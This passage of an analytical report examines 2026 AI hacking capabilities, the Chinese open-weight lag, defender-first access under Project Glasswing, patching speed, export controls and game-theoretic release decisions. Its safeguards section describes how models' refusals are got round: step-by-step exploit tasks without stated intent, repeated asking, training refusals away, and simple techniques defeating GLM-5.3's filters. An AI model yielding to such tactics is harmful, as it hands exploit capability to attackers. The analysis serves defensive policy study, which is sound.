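These differences may explain why two security companies thought the gap had closed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Neither task requires building a working exploit, the task on which CAISI measured the widest gap. CAISI had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards. If the companies tested the public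 versions, refusals may have lowered the American scores. Both results can be right, and a defender who worries about attackers finding simple flaws should not count on having four months.

Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, their lag depends partly on what American developers release. They can collect few answers to copy from a restricted model, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public might have slowed them as well as ordinary attackers.

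### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

The closest Chinese equivalent to a defender-first release came on 14 August, when Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai also reviewed security and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

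Those organisations received useful warnings about particular flaws, but Glasswing members could search their own code with the model itself. No Chinese developer appears to have given selected defenders early access to a model, or to run an ongoing vetted-access programme for them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

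If defenders take just under five months on average to deploy, as in the earlier worked example, only about 9% would finish within two weeks, even if no rival released anything.

The tests of GLM-5.3 disagree about how much the delay was protecting. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* brings three of them together:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated its lag at around four months.
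- Anthropic reported that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.
- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

If Anthropic's result is right, GLM-5.3 is almost a full substitute for Mythos in writing exploits. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its own restrictions were prudent and that open weights were dangerous. Irregular's result suggests that the model still struggles with long operations, and "at least once" is a generous way to count. GPT-6 Astra was also newer than the models GLM-5.3 would have to match to be four months behind the frontier.

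Irregular's test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source code gives a further reason for doubt. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The test's rules allowed this, but the score probably overstates how useful the model would be for finding unreported flaws.

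If the four-month estimate is right, open weights at about the level of the April frontier came out around 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. That is less than the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best head start for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Mythos Preview was well above the trend of its time, so a model four months behind the trend may not match Mythos Preview. But these weights came with little protection. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic got past its safeguards with fairly simple techniques. For exploit writing, this is the strongest evidence that defenders no longer had a head start from Mythos Preview over attackers who could not get past the filters on GPT-5.5.

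### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) covers more models than the government tests do. It compares 18 American and Chinese models on a Cyber Weapon Index, which averages two scores. The first measures whether a model finds flaws, including some that nobody had planted, in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The second measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack on a live company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole domain, with and without login details. Booz Allen scored the models using the network's logs, so false reports of success earned no points.

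Claude Mythos ranked first with an index of 80, scoring 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the attack. Booz Allen credited only one model with completing the full attack, but all except one got into the network, so at most one Chinese model failed to break in. An addendum with newer models has since replaced some of the original rankings, so Mythos's first place applies only to the models in the original comparison.

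The index does not estimate the lag in months, and its tests are hard to compare with AISI's. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells cyber and AI services to the US government and uses the results to urge the government to speed up its investment in AI for attack and defence. The scores may still be accurate, but confirmation by a second tester matters more for them than for AISI's.

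### The hosted models that outsiders have not tested

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a hacking test of Qwen4-Max, an earlier Qwen Max model or a Doubao Seed flagship. Protect AI's *Qwen2.5-Max Vulnerability Assessment* (2025) tested a hosted Qwen model's resistance to misuse rather than its hacking ability, and that model is long out of date.

The tests are harder to run on a model whose weights have not been released. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. To test Qwen4-Max, it would have to send its test questions to Alibaba, which could see them. CAISI switches off American developers' filters by arrangement with them, but it could not switch off Alibaba's, so a low score might reflect good filters rather than a weak model.

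The published four-month lag therefore applies to open-weight models, not to China as a whole. If the best hosted Chinese model is better than the best open one, China is less than four months behind the frontier; otherwise, the four-month figure is about right. The tests don't rule out that a Chinese developer has nearly caught up.

Alibaba's own figures suggest that it has caught up with the frontier, at least in programming. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* lists the model's reported coding score as 75.7, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, but notes that nobody has independently verified the numbers. Z.ai's record is a reason to discount such claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have been in its training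 data.

### Safeguards and the law

GLM-5.2 shows why a refusal rate can mislead. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step, without stating a criminal purpose, it refused none. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, but complied after being asked a few more times. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away.

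By November several Chinese developers were trying to remove hacking ability from their models. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive skills and stronger defensive ones. Mint, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Alibaba filtered material on attacks out of the training data for Qwen4-Max. Filtering is harder to bypass than a refusal, because a jailbreak cannot bring out what a model never learned. But if hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, much of it will survive the filter. A user with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method was a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect".

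Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider of a hosted service that finds a customer using it for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off that customer, keep records and report to the authorities. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they may do little about someone who attacks a foreign company through a server in Singapore.

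A second set of rules would govern what leaves the country. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to add 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that they ban or license. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, exporting a model's weights would require a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October had come near this; the largest used about a fifth as many.
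- It has at least two trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, which could be overall performance, one special skill or even the volume of use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that applies only if the developer also trained the model on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.

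Hacking is one of the stated reasons for China's proposed export controls on AI technology. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a ministry spokesperson's concern that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself might reach "non-state actors or malicious entities". American developers give a similar reason for restricting their models. A requirement to register exports took effect at once, and the rest of the proposal was open for public comment until 15 November.

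It is unclear how restrictive the rules would be. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that they would not cover access through websites and APIs, so Alibaba could keep selling Qwen4-Max abroad. They would also exempt technology already in the public domain, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry has promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development. The flow of open weights may hardly change if officials grant these licences freely, but otherwise the strongest Chinese models will probably remain available only through hosted services, as Qwen4-Max has.

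### When the attacker is a state

The argument that defenders get a useful window to repair flaws applies to attackers who depend on public releases. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A four-month gap between the best closed model and a comparable downloadable one gives defenders that long to repair flaws before groups like these can use the same capability. AISI draws this conclusion from its own figures, though it calls the window short.

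Commey counts theft and distillation among an attacker's routes. Chinese intelligence services may also be able to use a domestic model before its release, or a version from which the developer has removed nothing, and they can try to misuse American models. Anthropic said that the AI-run espionage campaign it disclosed in the autumn of 2025 was the work of a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude. Booz Allen adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country.

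In Commey's analysis, releasing a withheld model helps only those who do not already have a substitute. Suppose a state finds substitutes at a constant rate and needs four months on average. After six months, there is only a 22% chance that it still lacks one. For defenders left out of early access, Commey uses a baseline of about 17 months, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. At that pace, 70% of them would still lack a substitute after six months. Continued restriction would then delay the defenders much more than the state.

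This is a reason to let in more vetted defenders sooner, which would shorten their wait without shortening the criminals'. It still doesn't justify publishing the weights, which would help small-time criminals most. Patches also work against every attacker. A hospital that fixes a flaw in month two is safe from an intelligence service that would have used it in month three, even if the service had an equally good model all along. But the hospital would have no head start, because the service could find the flaw first.

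So the public lag is a reasonable guide to how long criminals must wait, but a poor guide to how long a state must. It may soon become a worse guide to Chinese ability in general. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views these capabilities as strategic assets. If developers weaken the models they release and the government keeps the strongest weights in China, AISI and CAISI will measure a growing lag even if Chinese laboratories and the agencies with access to them have not slowed down.

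## How fast defenders turn early access into protection

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, defenders had 16 days before GPT-5.5 went on sale with filters. They had about 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, if Anthropic's test is right. Early access helped defenders find flaws much faster but did far less to speed up shipping and installing patches, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much protection the head start gave.

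### What the early users found

Mozilla has had the clearest success, with its Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes two versions earlier. Because Mozilla maintains Firefox, it could fix the flaws without waiting for anyone else.

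Mythos helped Mozilla find bugs faster. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and thought defenders could find them all. He may be right in the long run, but one pass did not find them all. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Firefox 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 more.

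Cloudflare, which runs network services for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical, but it needed a lot of its own engineering to do so. Its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, estimates in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that a single AI agent usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a large code repository before its working memory fills up. Cloudflare therefore built a harness, which is software that divides the work among many agents. Some agents map the code, and about fifty others search at once, each for one kind of flaw in one place. A separate agent tries to disprove every finding. Later stages fill gaps in coverage, merge duplicates, check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside, start new searches from the results and write the reports. A defender who receives the model without a harness has to use part of the head start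 to build one.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is at the other extreme. Its first Mythos scan, in May, produced five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. R&D World reports that the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model's rollout "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Earlier AI tools had already searched curl and found more, so the easy flaws may have been gone. But Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (June 2026) reports 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and by November the project had confirmed 81 for the year, many of which the Mythos scan probably missed.

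### Found, patched and installed

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved some of the May figures, and the November ones come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
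| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, at a nearly steady pace of just over three a day. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches around the end of August. So when GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched under 2% of the candidates found by then. Over the whole period, the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At just over three patches a day, clearing them would take nearly four years.

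That projection is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports before any outside firm had checked them, and maintainers may reasonably ignore the trivial ones.

Other observers think even the published results are overstated. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 marked as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. The ledger omits the details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap between the ledger and the dashboard. Garrity also found mismatches between Anthropic's lists of advisories. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026)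 complains that outsiders had to take the company's word for too much. By either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of Anthropic's findings.

Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Anthropic announced in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. If the partners relied on ratings like Claude's, the true number could be much lower. Anthropic did not give the total number of these flaws that the partners had patched.

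Anthropic's other May figure suggests that patching speed depends more on owning the code than on having the best model. In three weeks, companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day, with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier to fix.

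None of these counts includes installation. Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" does not mean that users have widely installed the patch.

### Sixteen days against sixty-three

Landolt and colleagues took their 63-day average for fixing a known flaw from Edgescan, a security-testing company. Their game uses it as the time needed to patch every machine, so the average machine waits only about half as long and the defenders, if anything, patch too quickly.

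The table uses 63 days as the average wait instead, and assumes that an unpatched machine is equally likely to get the patch on any day. The last column adds two weeks for writing the patch, Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. Both columns assume that somebody found the flaw on the day of the Glasswing announcement.

| Day | What a rival or Anthropic had released | Machines protected if the patch was ready on day 0 | Machines protected if it took two weeks |
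|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | GPT-5.5, with filters | 22% | 3% |
| 63 | Fable 5, with filters | 63% | 54% |
| 143 | GLM-5.3, as open weights | 90% | 87% |

So almost no flaw found on the day of the announcement could have been fixed on most machines by the time GPT-5.5 arrived. But many Glasswing partners had started earlier. A partner that found a flaw four weeks before the announcement would have protected 38% of machines by day 16, compared with 3% if it had found the flaw on announcement day.

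The two-week average understates how long the typical serious flaw takes to patch. When Anthropic published that figure, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and the average presumably leaves out the 455 that were still open. Most candidate flaws had not yet reached a maintainer.

The wait also varies by product. Browsers and Windows computers can update within days, but Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, takes longer to fix. Hackaday explains that administrators have to replace that software everywhere it is installed, including inside every container image (a program packaged with all it needs to run), and that the usual scanners for outdated components don't find it.

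### Where the time goes

Anthropic's own bottleneck is checking the candidate flaws. By November, six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six. They judged 94% to be real, so reviewers spent most of their time confirming correct findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "real" generously, though, to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix.

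On 8 October, Anthropic began offering maintainers OSS Scanner, a service that sends them findings to sort out themselves. The work falls on people who were already short of time, some of whom had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down its reports. The curl project volunteered for the service and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on 5 November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the remaining report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The suggested patches usually needed more human work, and 11 of the bugs were still open when he wrote.

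Slow reporting is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic told them. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has repeatedly seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. An attacker could do the same, and OpenSSH now plans to release fixes more often instead of collecting them.

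Defenders then need time to test the patch. Bourzikas has met security teams that aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Regression tests check that a change has not broken something else. If they take a day, a team can meet the two-hour target only by skipping them. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke other code.

Human-made updates can fail as well. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April Microsoft update that could send some Windows servers into a restart loop. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers who do this get patches sooner, but they have to test the patches themselves or accept the risk.

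Finally, administrators have to keep up with the volume of patches. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Finding vulnerabilities faster has helped these companies ship far more fixes, but it has also given the hospitals and banks that use their products more updates to install.

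Administrators can remove much of the immediate danger from these flaws by first fixing the ones known to be under attack. By November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws publicly catalogued this year had entered the US government's list of such flaws. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws had not grown year over year in the first half of 2026. But the government's list can't include a flaw if nobody has noticed the attacks on it. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before a patch existed.

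### How a patch helps attackers

Attackers can work out a flaw from the patch that repairs it. Maintainers usually publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to update, but this delay does little against an attacker who can read the patch.

In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers who face two flaws get up to 54% of their exploits this way when installation is slow. With one flaw, the highest share is 21%. Attackers get no exploits this way once at least about 45% of machines install the patch each week, which covers all machines in a little over two weeks. That is roughly four times the speed the researchers derived from the 63-day figure.

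Google reported in November that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security.

A burst of patches during the defenders' head start therefore helps people who update quickly and can harm those who don't. Suppose no attacker would have found a certain flaw for a year. The patch protects a user who installs it this week, but a user who takes three months is now in more danger than before anyone found the flaw. If attackers were about to find it anyway, both users are better off. The case for rushing out patches is strongest when rival developers are close behind, because attackers would soon find more of the flaws anyway.

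### Who was left outside

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, few of them in power, water or healthcare. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in those sectors. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools. Even if only 200,000 did, the roughly 200 in the programme would be about 0.1% of them.

Early access protects more than the partners who receive it, because many of them maintain code that others depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. People who use a partner's software benefit from its patches without having access to the model. But the partner won't find flaws in those users' own programs or mistakes in how they set up their networks.

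R&D World points out that research laboratories, for example, have automated equipment in the same category as the industrial systems in AISI's Cooling Tower test. The security company Palo Alto Networks has an alliance meant to spread the benefits of the new models, but the partners R&D World lists are all consulting and IT firms. A laboratory that can't afford these firms has to wait for vendors' patches or use a public model.

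Some of the people left out got access later, though often after rivals had caught up. OSS Scanner opened to open-source maintainers on day 184, about six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Stenberg was supposed to get access to Mythos Preview in the spring, but after problems with the setup a third party ran the test for him, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. His project received its first reports from OSS Scanner on day 212. Meanwhile, excluded defenders could also search their code with public models, since both Claude and GPT-5.5 would still help with much defensive work.

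### How much time was left

In May, Lee Klarich, the technology chief of Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal. That period ended between mid-August and mid-October. Klarich knew the capabilities first-hand because his company had tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it also sells protection against them. GLM-5.3 came out within his range. About a month later, Google reported an attack operation that ran without a human. His estimate was reasonable for when the tools would spread but perhaps early for their routine use, since one such operation doesn't make these attacks normal.

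The NCSC's December advice concerns the next step up in capability. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, because open weights trail the frontier by four to six months. Astra was released on 3 September, so comparable open models would arrive between early January and early March, one to three months after his advice. If defenders wait an average of 63 days to install a patch, they would by then have installed between 41% and 77% of the patches already available in December.

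Haigh therefore urged organisations to fix flaws in internet-connected systems within hours rather than days, but Cloudflare has found that testing alone can take a day. Organisations can partly address this by depending less on any single patch. Haigh recommended disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also wanted organisations to take old systems offline if they couldn't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. Bourzikas argued for defences that block access to a flaw and for separating programs so that a break-in stays contained. Cloudflare sells products of this kind, but the NCSC, which doesn't, gives similar advice. An organisation can start on these measures without access to any restricted model.

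### When a rival's release helps defenders

An early end to exclusivity could help defenders outside the programmes, because a rival's release may be their first chance to use a model of this class. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 47 days before Anthropic offered Fable 5. In 47 days, at the average rate of remediation, a company would fix about half of the flaws it found in its own systems on the first day.

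A rival's model can be useful for finding vulnerabilities even if it is less capable than the leader's. Cloudflare found that other frontier models discovered a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview but often failed to combine them into a working attack. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in a collaboration with OpenAI and found 22 issues. The curl project treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, and the first Mythos scan had also produced one. Stenberg thought that if Anthropic had not reported its 45 findings, other people with capable models would probably have found them.

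The argument is strongest when the rival's filters work, because defenders can then search for flaws while attackers struggle to get exploits. But filters can also slow defenders down. Cloudflare could sort its findings much faster when each came with a working demonstration, which public models tend to refuse to produce.

Without effective filters, the benefit is doubtful. Landolt and colleagues found that defenders were hardly better off when both sides got a stronger model at the same time. But their game gives the defender the new model on the first day, so it can't show how a rival's release would affect defenders excluded from early access. It also omits the harm to excluded defenders when the selected partners lose their head start in securing software that everyone uses.

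Giving more companies access to models doesn't add maintainers to fix the flaws they find. If ten companies scan the same open-source library, its volunteers may receive ten reports of the same flaw. A rival's early release is therefore most useful to a company that was excluded from the defender-first release but writes its own software and employs people to fix it. A small hospital that runs other companies' products gains much less, because it still has to wait for their patches, and attackers may have the rival's model by then.

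## Why a developer holds back or releases when rivals are close

If defenders need months and a rival may need only weeks, a developer in Anthropic's position has to decide whether to wait at all. The decision depends on what it would lose by waiting, how much of the possible damage it takes into account, and what it expects the rival to do.

### Four outcomes of one decision

Suppose two developers have equally capable hacking models. Each can hold its model, giving it only to vetted defenders for now, or release it to all customers with imperfect safeguards.

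| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | some lost revenue; most harm averted; both gain a reputation for care | customers lost to the rival; little harm averted; some credit for caution |
| Developer releases | new customers; most of the harm, with blame and lawsuits aimed at one company | revenue shared; slightly more harm; blame divided and hard to trace |

Liability belongs mainly in the bottom row, because a company that has released nothing is hard to sue. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. A rival's release can weaken the threat of liability, because victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and courts often treat common industry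 practice as evidence of what is reasonable.

Commey writes a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus the share of the public harm that it takes into account, whether because of lawsuits, lost trust or its managers' consciences. In the following example, the numbers are invented and most attackers are assumed to need only one model, so a second release adds little harm.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's profit | Harm to the public | Payoff if it counts 10% of the harm | Payoff if it counts 30% |
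|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| releases | holds | 40 | 90 | 31 | 13 |
| holds | releases | 10 | 90 | 1 | −17 |
| releases | releases | 25 | 100 | 15 | −5 |

A developer that counts 10% of the harm does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. If both developers count 10%, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both release and get 15 each, although each would get 20 if both held. A developer that counts 30% does better by holding if its rival holds (20 against 13) and by releasing if its rival releases (−5 against −17). With these numbers, a developer must count more than about 22% of the harm to prefer holding when its rival holds.

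### When holding alone still pays

Once the rival has released, holding back in this example costs the developer 15 in profit and prevents only 10 in harm, so even a developer that cared about the public's losses as much as its own would release. Holding back alone is pointless in this sense when the rival's model is just as good and its safeguards are just as weak.

Better safeguards at the rival reverse the result. If the rival's release causes only 20 in harm because its filters work, and a poorly protected release by the developer would raise the total to 100, holding back prevents 80 in harm. A developer that counts 30% of the harm now gets 4 by holding back and −5 by releasing. The result also reverses if the developer's model is much better than the rival's, since attackers have no equal substitute. A developer should therefore check what its rival lets users do before concluding that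 its own restraint has become useless.

Some benefits of waiting, such as better protection against theft of the weights, don't depend on what rivals do. On 30 November 2026, 13 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

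Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Amodei is right, the six-week pause was a substantial setback. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays". But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that morning, after falling below their launch price the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. One morning's trading is little evidence about lost customers, but it is a reason to doubt that the stock market always forces a listed company to release.

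### When both hold without an agreement

Two developers that each count 30% of the harm could both hold without communicating, or both release, and in either case each would be responding sensibly to the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch a stag together if they trust each other but go after hares alone if they don't. With the numbers above, a developer should hold only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to hold. If it has three rivals and each is 85% likely to hold, the chance that all three hold is 61%, which is too low.

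Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety. They listed five conditions that make cooperation easier. Companies trust that others will cooperate, all of them gain a lot if everyone does, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that exploits the others' restraint gains little, and everyone suffers if nobody cooperates. The last four depend on the payoffs in the table. Heavier liability, for example, reduces the payoff of 31 that a developer gets by releasing alone.

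This argument assumes that developers can tell whether others are cooperating. A developer can see that a rival has put a model on sale, but it can't easily see how well the model's filters work. It may therefore mistake a careful release for a careless one and lower its own safeguards in response.

Repeated encounters can give even developers that count only 10% of the harm a reason to hold back. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and both release in every later round once either has released. A developer that releases while the other holds back gains 11 in the current round (31 instead of 20) but loses 5 in each later one. On average, it loses more than it gains if there is always at least a 69% chance of another round. Developers release new models every few months, so further rounds are likely, but a company that expects to fall behind soon or needs money urgently may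 care only about the current one.

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026, and OpenAI and Google gave them brief ones in September. This is consistent with unspoken cooperation, but each company also had its own reasons to be careful with a more dangerous model.

Amodei thinks restraint spreads through recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". In the payoff table, this effect would raise the profit from holding, even for a developer that holds alone. thezvi objects that Anthropic also has to race in capability to have this influence, which pushes others to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the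 field.

### The most confident developer decides

Developers can also disagree about the danger even when they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. All care only about the common good, but each relies on its own judgement. The step then happens more often than it should, because it takes only one agent who thinks it is beneficial.

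*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value, and may have paid too much. Likewise, the first developer to release a risky model tends to be the one that most underestimated the risk.

Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the net benefit with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also one unit, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly release 16% of the time. With four developers making independent errors, the chance that at least one would release is 50%. If the prospect of revenue made each of them half a unit more optimistic, that chance would rise to 77%.

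Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone on their own judgement. Agents can deliberate together, defer to a common authority, or each require stronger evidence before acting. In the example without the revenue bias, four developers could bring their combined error rate back to 16% if each released only when its estimated benefit exceeded about 0.7 units. A developer could adopt this threshold alone, but it would help little if the others still released whenever their estimates exceeded zero.

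The events of April 2026 resemble the model. OpenAI had more confidence in existing safeguards than Anthropic did, and its judgement determined what the public could buy. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, because the curse concerns how often well-meaning groups make mistakes, and the most optimistic member is sometimes right.

Developers' errors also aren't independent. If several developers rely on the same AISI tests, four companies may be making only one or two separate judgements. One company is then less likely to make a mistake the others avoid, but all of them are more likely to miss the same danger.

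A more basic objection is that society benefits from people who act without permission. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. If developers had all waited for the most cautious among them, companies outside Project Glasswing would have gone longer without a capable tool for finding flaws. The case for conformity is stronger for open weights than for a hosted model, because releasing weights can't be undone.

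### What race models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the best-known model of careless competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

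The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model includes this as "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team is just as happy if a rival wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose more safety, the second team would cut its own precautions to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.2, the same lead allows full safety.

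Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that a race can become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know each other's capabilities. If that holds for hacking models, AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview might have made Anthropic less willing to wait.

The race model applies only in part, because it assumes that one winner takes everything and that a single disaster decides the outcome. Several companies can sell hacking models at the same time, and the damage accumulates over many attacks. Limiting a finished model to defenders also doesn't directly slow its developer's research, although the lost revenue may. The race model therefore fits Anthropic's postponement of its next training run better than it fits Project Glasswing. In the stag hunt, knowing what rivals are doing can help, because a developer that can verify a rival's restraint has less reason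 to fear being left behind.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

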